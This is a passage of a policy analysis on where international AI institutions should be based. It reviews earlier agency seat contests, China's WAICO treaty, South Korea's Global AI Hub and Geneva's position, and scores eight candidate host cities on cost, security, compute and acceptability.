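The points in the first round favoured cities with broad support more than a single vote would have, because second and third choices also counted. The draw then gave the finalists equal chances, although Milan had led both earlier rounds. It was quick and nobody could buy the result, but the loser received neither compensation nor a reason for losing. Italy and the city of Milan went to the EU's Court of Justice, complaining among other things that Amsterdam's permanent building was not ready. The agency had to use temporary offices in Amsterdam from March 2019 until early 2020.

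When members are choosing a host for an office, drawing lots to break a tie may be better than months of further bargaining. It would be a poor way to choose a site for an AI laboratory unless both finalists had already met every security and electricity requirement. Members might also prefer to agree before any draw, while neither finalist knows who will lose, that the loser will get a second facility.

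### The anti-money-laundering authority, 2024

The Court of Justice dismissed the Italian challenges in July 2022 but changed how the EU chooses seats. Governments had treated the location of an agency as theirs alone to decide. The court held that their choice had no binding force in EU law and that the decision belonged to the EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. Amsterdam kept the medicines agency because Parliament and the Council had since named it in a regulation.

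The European Parliament and the Council of the EU faced their first big test of joint selection when they chose a seat for the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which was to have more than 400 staff. Nine cities applied, and representatives of both institutions questioned them at public hearings in January 2024. The two institutions voted together on February 22, with 27 votes each. Frankfurt won with 28 of the 54 votes, and Madrid came second with 16.

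A city needed at least 28 votes for a majority, one more than either institution had, so it could not win with governments alone, even if all 27 supported it. This rule helps candidates who can campaign among parties as well as national governments. It may also favor large countries, which have more members of Parliament, though a single selection is little evidence for that.

Parliament's involvement also made the process more open, because applicants had to defend their offers in public. A world AI treaty would have no parliament, but it could copy the equal split of votes by giving half to the states that supply most of the chips and frontier models and half to all other members. Neither group could then impose a host on the other.

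### Whether published criteria change the outcome

The Green Climate Fund's board published what it wanted from a host and had six of its members evaluate the bids, visit the sites and rate each country on five criteria. These were legal status, privileges and immunities, financial arrangements, administrative support, and local facilities. The 24 board members then voted in secret in October 2012, eliminating one country per round. Groen's account allows a comparison of the ratings with the order in which the candidates went out:

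| Country | Rating on the five criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | All green | Out in round 1 |
| **Mexico** | One yellow, for local facilities | Out in round 2 |
| **Poland** | One red, for privileges and immunities | Out in round 3 |
| **Namibia** | Yellow for legal status and local facilities | Out in round 4 |
| **Germany** | All green | Out in round 5 |
| **South Korea** | All green | Won |

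Switzerland received a perfect score in the evaluation but was eliminated before a country that had received a red light. A Swiss participant had warned that regional alliances might eliminate Geneva in the first round, but a superior dismissed the idea, citing the evaluation. A UN employee in Geneva blamed the three European candidates for splitting Europe's votes. South Korea had also promised large contributions. The ratings may still have had some effect, since both finalists had received only green lights.

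The criteria seem to have mattered even less in a vote earlier that year on the seat of a new scientific panel on biodiversity. The UN Environment Programme had issued a list of criteria that included transport, a capable local workforce and legal immunity. Johnson notes that South Korea carefully addressed the list, offered to pay more than half of the panel's annual operating budget, and led every round until the last, which Germany won. Port of Spain and Milan also lost after leading, so an early lead is a weak predictor of the result.

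For the medicines agency, the European Commission assessed all 19 bids against six criteria but did not rank them. The criteria included a fair geographical spread of agencies and a site that would be ready when Britain left the EU. The governments chose Amsterdam, although its building was unfinished and the Netherlands already hosted Europol, the EU's police agency.

Criteria had more effect when someone could use them to exclude a bid. Sustainable Energy for All ran its own selection and dropped Italy and Barbados because their bids did not meet its requirements. It then negotiated with the remaining three countries. Published criteria may also discourage candidates with no chance of winning from bidding, which vote counts would not show.

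An AI institution could separate technical screening from the political vote. Technical staff would first test each site against minimum requirements for power, physical security, legal immunity and visas, and only sites that passed would go to a vote. States would still choose for political reasons, but they could not choose a site where the laboratory would not work. The members would have to adopt the requirements before they knew who was bidding, or governments would write them to fit their preferred sites.

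### How the seat affects recruitment and work

Researchers have studied how institutions benefit their host cities much more than the reverse. Dairon and Badache, in *Understanding International Organizations' Headquarters as Ecosystems*, try to address this gap with 50 interviews in Geneva. They argue that being near each other helps organizations share services, meet the same diplomats and hire from a common pool of workers, but only if somebody takes the lead in making them cooperate. They also cite Badache's finding that the UN Secretariat tends to recruit locally. Local hiring saves money, but in an AI laboratory it could give the host more influence than its formal share of posts suggests.

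The UN Environment Programme, which the General Assembly placed in Nairobi in the 1970s, is an example of how location can hamper an institution. Maria Ivanova attributes the choice more to politics in the Assembly than to concern for effectiveness. She argues that the location made it harder to attract qualified staff and coordinate with other environmental bodies. This is only one case, and the programme's small budget would have limited it anywhere. The choice also achieved its purpose, which was to give developing countries their first UN headquarters.

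The medicines agency has firmer numbers because it surveyed its employees in 2017, before the vote. The survey indicated that more than 65% would move to the most popular candidate cities, but fewer than 30% to some of the others. Even though it was moving to Amsterdam, one of the popular choices, the agency warned in August 2018 that it expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It postponed some of its work, including new guidelines, so that it could keep evaluating medicines.

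Those employees already had jobs and homes in London, so the survey is better evidence about moving an institution than about starting one. A new AI laboratory would still have reason to run a similar survey before the members vote. It could ask a few hundred of the engineers and safety researchers it hopes to hire which candidate cities they would accept, and give the members the answers along with the bids.

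## Contests to host AI bodies since 2023

Since 2023, governments have competed to host AI bodies without the ballots and runoffs that decided where earlier institutions would be based. Britain, China and South Korea each proposed to host some international AI work and then looked for partners. Switzerland has mostly tried to keep the organizations it already hosts.

### London's bid, 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told a technology conference that he wanted the country to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He cited £100 million for an expert taskforce, which he said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety, and £900 million for computing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. Britain would host the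 first global summit on AI safety later that year.

Sunak made the offer without naming an organization, its founding members or the terms for its headquarters, and much of his speech was a pitch to technology investors.

When journalists asked that month why other countries should follow a medium-sized one, Sunak replied that Britain was a leader in AI. This was only a partial answer, because being good at AI does not give a country authority over companies elsewhere, and since leaving the EU Britain has had a much smaller market to use as leverage over them. Size matters less for testing models. Britain had experts, money and the companies' promise of access, and it didn't need other governments' permission to begin.

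At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration created no regulator. Britain turned its taskforce into a national AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The US announced its own institute during the summit, which left little room for a single testing body in London. The network of national institutes that formed a year later did not include China.

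The summits also moved on from Britain, to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and the British institute provides its secretariat, which is the closest Britain has come to hosting an international body.

### Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its intended headquarters, at the city's annual AI conference on July 26, 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the proposed benefits. China's government presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

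The case for Shanghai rested mainly on its industry. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary for the same broadcaster, cited about 990 regional headquarters of multinational companies, a cluster of AI firms and zones where officials can try out new regulations. Gu Jie, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told the local outlet Knews that rules need testing in real use, and that the city's hospitals and factories offer many opportunities for it. Gu also expected Shanghai's international links to help spread China's ideas about governance abroad, a kind of influence that hosts usually hope for but their supporters seldom mention so openly.

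TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that for almost a year no country formally announced it would join the organization. Then 29 states signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Most members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN were among the signatories, according to Magliveras (2026).

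UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This lent WAICO some of the UN's standing, although Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system.

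Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. The conference that opened the day after the ceremony drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some governments probably needed more time, and eight more states signed on July 30 and 31. Chinese state television named them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

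### What the Shanghai treaty provides

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the treaty confines WAICO to civilian AI. The organization is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build expertise, coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and support open-source AI. None of these functions involves inspecting data centers or testing a company's models without its agreement.

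The structure is simple, with a Council of all members and a Secretariat. Xu's 2025 commentary had described a far more ambitious body, with votes for companies, a rapid response unit and a fund financed by a royalty on commercial AI revenue. None of these appears in Magliveras's account of the treaty. Leaving them out probably made the treaty easier to sign, since governments and companies would have fought over a royalty for years.

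The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet, and it tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides. Once all 38 founders had ratified, a session would need at least 26 members, and if exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. On this reading, China has no veto. Its influence would come from hosting and paying for the organization, and from members that want its technology.

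Magliveras worries about WAICO's early period because its treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of those two abstained, a single vote could decide a matter. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but rules and financial arrangements adopted by a handful of states would already be in place when others joined.

China's legislature approved ratification of the treaty on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to ratify and would press ahead with getting the organization running, Xinhua reported. At that point the treaty needed two more ratifications.

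WAICO's members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of members and a further class for the poorest. The Council may take a member's level of development into account. It may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, if this does not distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects. These rules would let China or its companies contribute far more than China's assessed share. The Council has to approve outside contributions, but it may find them hard to refuse if WAICO is short of money.

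Magliveras describes no clause on privileges and immunities. If there is none, WAICO's protection in Shanghai would depend largely on a headquarters agreement with China, which would have to settle, among other things, whether Chinese authorities could demand the organization's data. In August 2026 WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A member that cared about WAICO's independence would have the most leverage now, before the staff move in.

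### Why Western governments stayed out

The treaty is open to every state, subject to the Council's approval, so nobody has formally excluded the US or EU members. Magliveras expects the EU to stay away because it already has binding rules in its AI Act. That seems a weak reason by itself. WAICO's functions are mostly training, coordination and technology exchange, and a country could take part in those while enforcing the AI Act at home.

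Distrust of China's intentions probably explains more. Xu's commentary quotes and rejects a US State Department warning that WAICO might export "techno-authoritarian governance." TNW, citing Reuters, reports that at the UN's dialogue in Geneva, a week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. The American argument hardly applies to WAICO, which will regulate very little, but the exchange shows why the US would not want to strengthen a Chinese-led organization that promotes Chinese models to developing countries.

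The US has also been gathering partners through Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, which has 24 signatories. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, sees WAICO as an apparent response to Pax Silica. WAICO and Pax Silica do different work, so a country could in principle belong to both.

WAICO's seat in China also appears to bring it under American chip restrictions, so it will presumably rely on Chinese chips and models. This may be acceptable to members that join to get affordable technology, but it makes them more dependent on the host.

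### South Korea's Global AI Hub

South Korea invited existing international organizations to put their AI work in one place, rather than proposing a new treaty organization. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), Kim Woochang, the president's AI policy secretary, came up with the idea after Asia-Pacific leaders meeting in Gyeongju in 2025 had agreed to an AI center in the country. The prime minister then led a task force to win over the organizations.

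In March 2026 six UN agencies signed a letter of intent: the International Labour Organization, the World Health Organization, the World Food Programme, the UN Development Programme, the International Organization for Migration and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Four of them have their headquarters in Geneva. By the launch of the Global AI Hub in Seoul on May 21, nine international organizations and five development banks had joined a shared statement. ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) quotes the agency's secretary-general as saying that such initiatives are "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere."

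A letter of intent commits its signatories to little. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea’s UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) noted in March that this one left open the hub's legal status, immunities, staffing and funding, and that Korea had yet to announce a headquarters agreement. The outlet expected the hub to do applied work, such as training and projects shared between agencies, while Geneva remained the diplomatic center. It also said the result might be smaller than the rhetoric suggested, perhaps a training platform or several functions spread across different sites.

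Asia Business Daily's account of how Korea won comes from the winning side, mostly unnamed officials and the office of a ruling-party legislator who led negotiations. They say South Korea competed against the US, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. By their account, the other countries offered far more money, and international staff from the US and Europe preferred to work in Western countries, but Korea won because it brought a plan when the agencies had neither AI experts nor a strategy. Under the plan, specialists would first build a shared AI platform, and each agency would then apply it in its own programs.

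This account includes no figures for the rival offers, and the officials had a strong incentive to credit their own skill. It is also unclear whether all seven were bidding for the same thing, since Korea had largely designed the hub itself. Still, the account fits Groen's finding from European cities that bidders did better when their priorities resembled those of the institution's staff. An agency that has just lost American funding may value a finished plan, but it would also value money.

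The same officials said that Korea was recognized as a place where agencies could share data safely without depending on the US or China. Breeze in Busan is more skeptical of claims of neutrality, because South Korea is an American treaty ally and deeply involved in the chip industry. It argues that Korea should instead promise to keep its allies' interests out of the hub's work. The agencies could test that promise by asking who will supply the cloud services. If the supplier is American, the agencies will still depend on the US even if Korea keeps its promise.

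Korea expects commercial benefits. Cha Jiho, the legislator, said that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. In May the government was still negotiating how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean. A hub staffed mostly by the host would be closer to a national program with UN partners.

Korea has continued to sign up partners since the launch. In September its finance minister and the president of the African Development Bank signed another letter of intent, for a Korea-Africa AI hub that would support the use and financing of AI in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026). Such promises are easy to obtain, and the harder test will be whether agencies assign staff and money after the opening, which the government wants in 2027.

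### The competition among Korean cities

The agencies agreed to come to Korea before a host city had been chosen. In April 2026, parliament provided 500 million won for selecting the site, under the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency, according to *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026). The government planned to invite bids in the second half of the year and choose a city between late 2026 and early 2027.

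Goyang, northwest of Seoul, is one of the bidders. Its main asset is KINTEX, the country's largest exhibition center, where the hub could start work immediately. Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026) reports that the city also advertises a 40-minute trip to Incheon airport and an 18-minute train to Seoul Station. Goyang wants to build an "AI for Peace" theme around its closeness to the demilitarized zone with North Korea, though that location might also be a security concern. Its mayor hopes the hub will attract other institutions and companies and turn the commuter town into a self-sustaining city.

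Expectations this high may exceed what the project was set up to do. The ETNews article *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) calls the hub the "Geneva of the AI era," and Goyang is bidding on the assumption that it will develop international regulations and standards. But the six agencies that signed the letter in March mostly deal with jobs, health, food, development and migration, and the letter gave the hub no power to make rules.

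A domestic contest can still help the agencies, because cities may compete to offer better offices and housing. But the Korean government makes the choice, and it may care more about regional development than about international schools or jobs for staff members' partners. The agencies could protect themselves by not signing a headquarters agreement until they have seen the site.

### Geneva and the cities courting its organizations

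Swiss officials told the Financial Times that about 20 countries, including Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are trying to attract organizations or staff away from Geneva (Swissinfo, *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva*). One official said some governments had offered a sum for every person they could move, and called it "blatant poaching." These accusations come from the country that could lose the organizations, and the report gives no amounts or documents. However, the World Health Organization has proposed transferring some headquarters functions to Lyon, and the International Labour Organization is shifting staff to its training center in Turin.

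Most of Geneva's rivals want to specialize in one field rather than match its range of organizations. Lyon is seeking health organizations and Bonn environmental ones, while Spain wants Valencia, where the UN already does some of its AI work, to become a center for digital technology and data. An AI secretariat would appeal to such a city because it would be small and new, with no existing headquarters to leave.

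Switzerland has a large stake in Geneva's international organizations, which its foreign ministry estimates generate about 4 billion francs of economic activity a year. The federal government approved 269 million francs in response to the funding crisis. The package includes emergency help for agencies, better conference and digital facilities, and an interest-free loan of 78 million francs to renovate buildings. Part of it supports Geneva's ambitions in AI.

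Swiss officials insist they are not trying to outspend their rivals. They argue that the cost of rebuilding conference facilities, administrative support and diplomatic contacts can offset the savings from lower rents and salaries elsewhere. This is plausible for an organization that meets governments every week, but much less persuasive for a software team or an accounts department. That may explain why agencies are moving functions out and leaving their headquarters where they are.

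About 185 countries have permanent missions in Geneva, and six of them, including Belize and some Pacific island states, opened theirs in the past two years. These new missions are good evidence that the city still matters for diplomacy, because small countries can afford only a few missions and choose their locations carefully.

Geneva's AI diplomacy builds on this advantage. Brookings notes that the ITU held its AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society around the time of the UN Dialogue's first session. Geneva is also due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, in 2027. In 2024 Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing and expertise. The network appeals to the same governments as WAICO but has far less money.

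The Korean hub shows that keeping headquarters only partly protects Geneva when the growth is in technical work. If the International Labour Organization or the World Health Organization hires AI specialists in Korea, it will still be based in Geneva and Swiss statistics will show no loss, but the new jobs will be elsewhere.

### Switzerland and a "CERN for AI"

Switzerland hosts CERN and is one of its members, but the EU could leave it out of an AI laboratory named after CERN. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared the EU's planned AI data centers to CERN, and Switzerland is not a member of the EU, which would fund them.

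The EU has not founded a laboratory on the scale that Juijn and colleagues proposed. Its nearest equivalent for researchers is RAISE, a virtual institute that the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 to pool computing, data and money for science that uses AI. RAISE draws on Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. Switzerland lost full access to that program in 2021, after breaking off talks on a wider treaty with the EU, and regained it in 2025. Swiss researchers are therefore better placed than when the idea of a European AI laboratory first became popular.

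Access to a program does not guarantee access to its most sensitive parts. In 2021 the European Commission proposed excluding Swiss, British and Israeli researchers from some quantum and space projects, arguing that the EU needed to control strategic technology. It could make the same argument about frontier AI with more force.

The laboratory's legal form would matter most for hosting. Switzerland would have little prospect of getting the headquarters of a Joint Undertaking, which EU legislators control. A treaty organization like CERN could sit on Swiss soil and admit Switzerland as a founding member on the same terms as France or Germany. Swiss diplomats who want the laboratory nearby should therefore try to influence the choice of form, which EU governments may settle before they discuss any site.

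### Proposers, members and the arguments they used

A government that proposes a body has a large advantage in the contest to host it. China named one of its own cities as the host in the treaty, so other states could only sign or stay away. Korea designed a hub around what it could offer. Britain had a similar opportunity in 2023 but proposed a role instead of an organization, so there was nothing for others to join. A government that proposes a body with a draft treaty, a building and a budget ready can largely avoid the kind of vote that early leaders lost in older contests.

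The drawback is that governments that dislike the host show their objection by not joining. In the Arms Trade Treaty's vote on where to put its secretariat, the states that supported Port of Spain lost but remained in the treaty. States that objected to Shanghai had no comparable vote in which they could oppose the choice and still remain members.

It is hard to say how much of WAICO's narrow membership is due to its host city and how much to its sponsor. China also proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and put it in Beijing, and the US discouraged its allies from joining, yet Britain, France and Germany were among its 57 founding members. They accepted a Chinese headquarters for a bank that offered contracts and a share in its decisions. They may see less to gain from WAICO, and they worry more about China's influence over AI than over roads and power stations. Putting WAICO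 in Geneva under the same sponsor might therefore have won over few such countries.

Britain's summit attracted both the US and China, but signing a declaration required almost nothing of them. The Korean hub has not yet needed both countries' agreement, because its partners are agencies and banks, whose member states have not been asked to join anything. The US or China could still object when the agencies' governing bodies discuss funding.

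Security and infrastructure played a small part in all of these campaigns. The sites' backers talked about companies, airports, conference halls and diplomatic contacts. Sunak came closest to addressing a testing body's needs when he announced access to the companies' models, and the Koreans mentioned safe data sharing. Backers said little publicly about protection against foreign intelligence services, the supply of chips after a change in export rules, or the power of the host's courts. That omission is reasonable for offices that hold few secrets. But a government that won such an office might later offer the same city for a laboratory, and the institution's members would then have to consider these issues for the first time.

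## Candidate locations compared

Eight locations could plausibly host an international AI institution: Geneva, Vienna, London, the United States, Shanghai, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The US could offer New York for diplomacy or the San Francisco area for access to AI laboratories. States comparing the locations would want to know whether both the US and China would accept the host, how well its law protects an institution, whom it lets into the country and how secure the site would be. They would also consider its computing capacity and electricity supply, its distance from AI companies, and its costs. Published figures cover only some of these factors.

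### Compute, embassies and salaries

As of May 2025, the US had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share in 2025 at less than 5%. These shares may have shifted since, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

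The five largest known AI data centers are all American. In late November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, up from the 946 MW it had listed earlier that month. The next largest were Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic (1,037 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few is uncertain. The gap between the US and China is much wider than that margin. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

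The company that controls a data center may be based in another country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An institution that rents computing in London or Singapore may therefore be renting it from an American company.

Geneva had 186 permanent missions to the UN in 2026, according to Fondation pour Genève (2026). Singapore has 76 embassies and high commissions. Lowy Institute's *European and American cities host the most diplomatic missions* ranks cities by the number of foreign diplomatic posts they hosted in 2023. It counts posts from only 66 countries and territories, so it may undercount posts in cities where poorer states are well represented.

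The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) adjusts UN salaries to living costs by adding a percentage to base pay. ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026) lists this percentage for May 2026 as 90.7% in Switzerland and 42.8% in South Korea. A post with a base salary of $100,000 would cost $190,700 in Geneva and $142,800 in Seoul, before school fees and other benefits. These figures change from month to month with exchange rates, so small differences between cities mean little.

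| Candidate | UN salary supplement, May 2026 | Place in Lowy's list, 2023 | International organizations based there, 2023 | Share of world AI compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva** | 90.7% | 4th | 135 | No figure |
| **Vienna** | 54.2% | 5th | 156 | No figure for Austria (EU: under 5%) |
| **London** | 79.6% | 9th | 284 | No figure |
| **New York** | 75.6% | 3rd | 53 | About 75% (whole US) |
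| **San Francisco** | 79.7% | Not in the top 19 | 13 | About 75% (whole US) |
| **Shanghai** | No figure (Beijing: 52.9%) | Not in the top 19 | 15 | 15% (all China) |
| **Seoul** | 42.8% | 13th | 76 | No figure |
| **Singapore** | 67.7% | 19th | 111 | No figure |
| **UAE** | 55.9% | Not in the top 19 | 32 (Dubai) | No figure |

The organization counts come from the Union of International Associations' *Cities in which international organization headquarters are located, ranked by continent* (2024). They include nongovernmental organizations, which explains how London can have more than twice as many as Geneva without being a larger center of diplomacy.

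### The case for and against each candidate

Geneva's missions have about 4,000 staff, and the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) counts more than 3,500 meetings a year in the city, so delegates who come for one meeting can attend several. Switzerland also has a settled body of law for hosting international institutions and, with Singapore, the most AI researchers per head of population, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026). The main objection is cost. The political scientist JB Bae, in IPS's *Trump's Cuts are Pushing the UN out of Geneva*, adds that the city's pay and benefits have insulated officials from the people they serve. School fees there often reach $45,000 a year per child, and UN grants cover most of that. Bae's criticism applies best to agencies that work with refugees or patients, whereas an AI secretariat would mainly serve governments, most of which are already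 represented in Geneva.

Vienna offers many of the same advantages for less money. It has housed the IAEA since the 1950s, so people there know how to run inspections, and both the US and China already send delegations. The main drawback is Austria's weak espionage law, although parliament could fix it.

London's strength is that it hosts both the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. No other candidate outside the US has both. But Britain shares intelligence with the US under the Five Eyes arrangement, so China would have good reason to think that anything a London laboratory learned about Chinese models would reach Washington. London is also nearly as expensive as San Francisco.

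The US has the computing capacity, the leading AI companies and, in New York, a diplomatic mission from nearly every country. These advantages are hard to match for an institution that needs to train frontier models or talk to the people who do. However, the US controls entry and has used that power against invited delegates, and Congress can override a headquarters agreement. Chinese engineers would need American visas, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to send their model weights to California. Local politics could also slow a large site. Brookings reports that some American counties have stopped approving new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing.

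Shanghai already has the treaty that makes it the seat of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and its backers can offer developing countries cheap open models and a large industry. A site there would give China a reason to open its companies to an institution it would otherwise distrust. But the United States is very unlikely to take part, and its export rules would cut the institution off from the best chips. Chinese chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

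South Korea has the lowest UN salary supplement of the eight, and its government has already persuaded UN agencies to locate there. Bae considers it a natural host, along with Poland and Chile, because it went from receiving aid to giving it and has the money and political will. Its cost advantage is less certain than the UN's figures suggest. Those figures show Seoul as only slightly more expensive than Nairobi, but a price index from the Government of Canada (2026) shows it as about 50% more expensive. The larger objections are that South Korea is an American ally and that Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

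Singapore's main advantage is political. It has close ties with both the United States and China, whose defense officials meet there most years at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference. It also has English-speaking courts and many engineers. But it has little land or spare electricity, and some of the large data centers that serve the region are across the strait in Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two near Johor Bahru. An institution in Singapore would also need an American license to buy its own chips.

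The UAE can build quickly and has the money to do so. The Times of Israel described plans in 2025 for a campus in Abu Dhabi covering 26 square kilometers, with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers, the first of them to open in 2026 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to the same article, Washington had earlier restricted chip exports to the UAE because of its close ties to China. Those ties might help an institution that wanted both the United States and China as members. But the Iranian strikes of March 2026 showed that the UAE's data centers are vulnerable to attack.

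The next table turns these judgments into scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The American scores are for the San Francisco area. All the scores are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change many of them by a point. The cost scores are based on the UN's salary supplements, using Beijing's figure for Shanghai. The others are judgments based on the law, incidents and figures discussed so far. The acceptability scores are the least certain, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a list of hosts it would accept.

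| Candidate | Acceptable to US and China | Legal protection | Control of entry | Security | Compute and power | Near AI companies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Vienna** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **London** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **United States** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Shanghai** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **South Korea** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
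| **Singapore** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **UAE** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

### A secretariat

A secretariat that convenes the world's governments needs a host that will admit every member's delegation. A member whose delegation is kept out loses part of what it joined for, and low rents will not make up for that. New York fails this test as the only seat, but it still works as one of two because a meeting can move to the other when the US refuses a visa. Shanghai is doubtful because China has less experience of admitting delegations from every state to a permanent headquarters, and the US might not send one.

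The other criteria matter only for ranking the hosts that remain. The most important is how many states already have diplomats in the city, followed by legal protection and cost. Access to compute and closeness to AI companies hardly matter for an office that writes reports and arranges meetings.

Geneva comes first on this reasoning, and its extra cost is small when divided among member states. A secretariat of 50 staff with an average base salary of $100,000 would cost about $9.5 million a year in pay in Geneva and $7.7 million in Vienna. Split equally among the UN's 193 members, the $1.8 million difference would be less than $10,000 each. In practice the shares would be unequal, and a state that pays the UN's minimum share of 0.001% would save $18 a year by choosing Vienna. If that state has a mission in Geneva but none in Vienna, a single plane ticket to Vienna would cost far more than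 it saved.

Vienna is a good second choice for a smaller group of members. The Lowy Institute ranks it directly behind Geneva, but that ranking is based mostly on countries that can afford many embassies. An institution with 40 members could check which of them have diplomats in each city. Seoul and Singapore would suit a regional body better than a global one.

### Nairobi and the case for a lower-income host

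None of the eight candidates is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Governments there have a fair complaint if every important AI institution is in a rich country or in China. The UN already has a headquarters outside those countries, in Nairobi. It is the fourth-largest UN headquarters and the only one in the Global South, according to IPS's *A Crisis-Stricken UN’s Frantic Hunt for Low-Cost Locations*. The UN Environment Programme and UN-Habitat, which works on cities and housing, are based there, and several other agencies have offices in the city. In 2025 the UN was considering moving its population fund and UN Women there from New York.

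Nairobi is also an established center for international organizations. It had the headquarters of 59 in 2023, compared with 53 in New York by the same count. Its UN salary supplement was 39.6% in May 2026, so the 50 staff in the example above would cost about $7 million, a little less than in Seoul. Kenya has no frontier AI company to protect, and neither the US nor China has reason to see it as a competitor in AI.

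Supporters also make a political argument. Bae argues that a system run from Geneva, New York and a few donor capitals can be accused of representing a past era. Bae thinks institutions closer to the communities they serve would be harder to displace, though moving offices alone could recreate the same insulated professional world in a cheaper city. An AI secretariat in Nairobi would have to hire and consult locally to avoid this.

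The first objection to Kenya is instability. The UN Human Rights Office expressed deep concern in June 2025 after protests across the country in which, according to The New York Times, at least 8 people died and hundreds were injured. IPS suggested that continued turmoil might make the UN reconsider moving more offices there. An office in Kenya would need good evacuation plans and copies of its records elsewhere, but the risk is hardly a reason to rule the country out, since staff can work from another city for a month.

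Ivanova raised an older worry about the environment programme, that being in Nairobi makes it harder to recruit specialists and coordinate with bodies in Geneva. Video meetings have made this less of a problem than it was in the 1970s, but they haven't removed it. An AI secretariat would need fewer rare specialists than a laboratory.

A testing laboratory would be harder to set up in lower-income countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries have data centers with the computing power essential for advanced AI development. Most lower-income countries would therefore have to import the chips, the engineers who maintain them and perhaps the power equipment. This is possible because a testing laboratory needs only about 3 MW, but it would take longer and give suppliers more chances to interfere.

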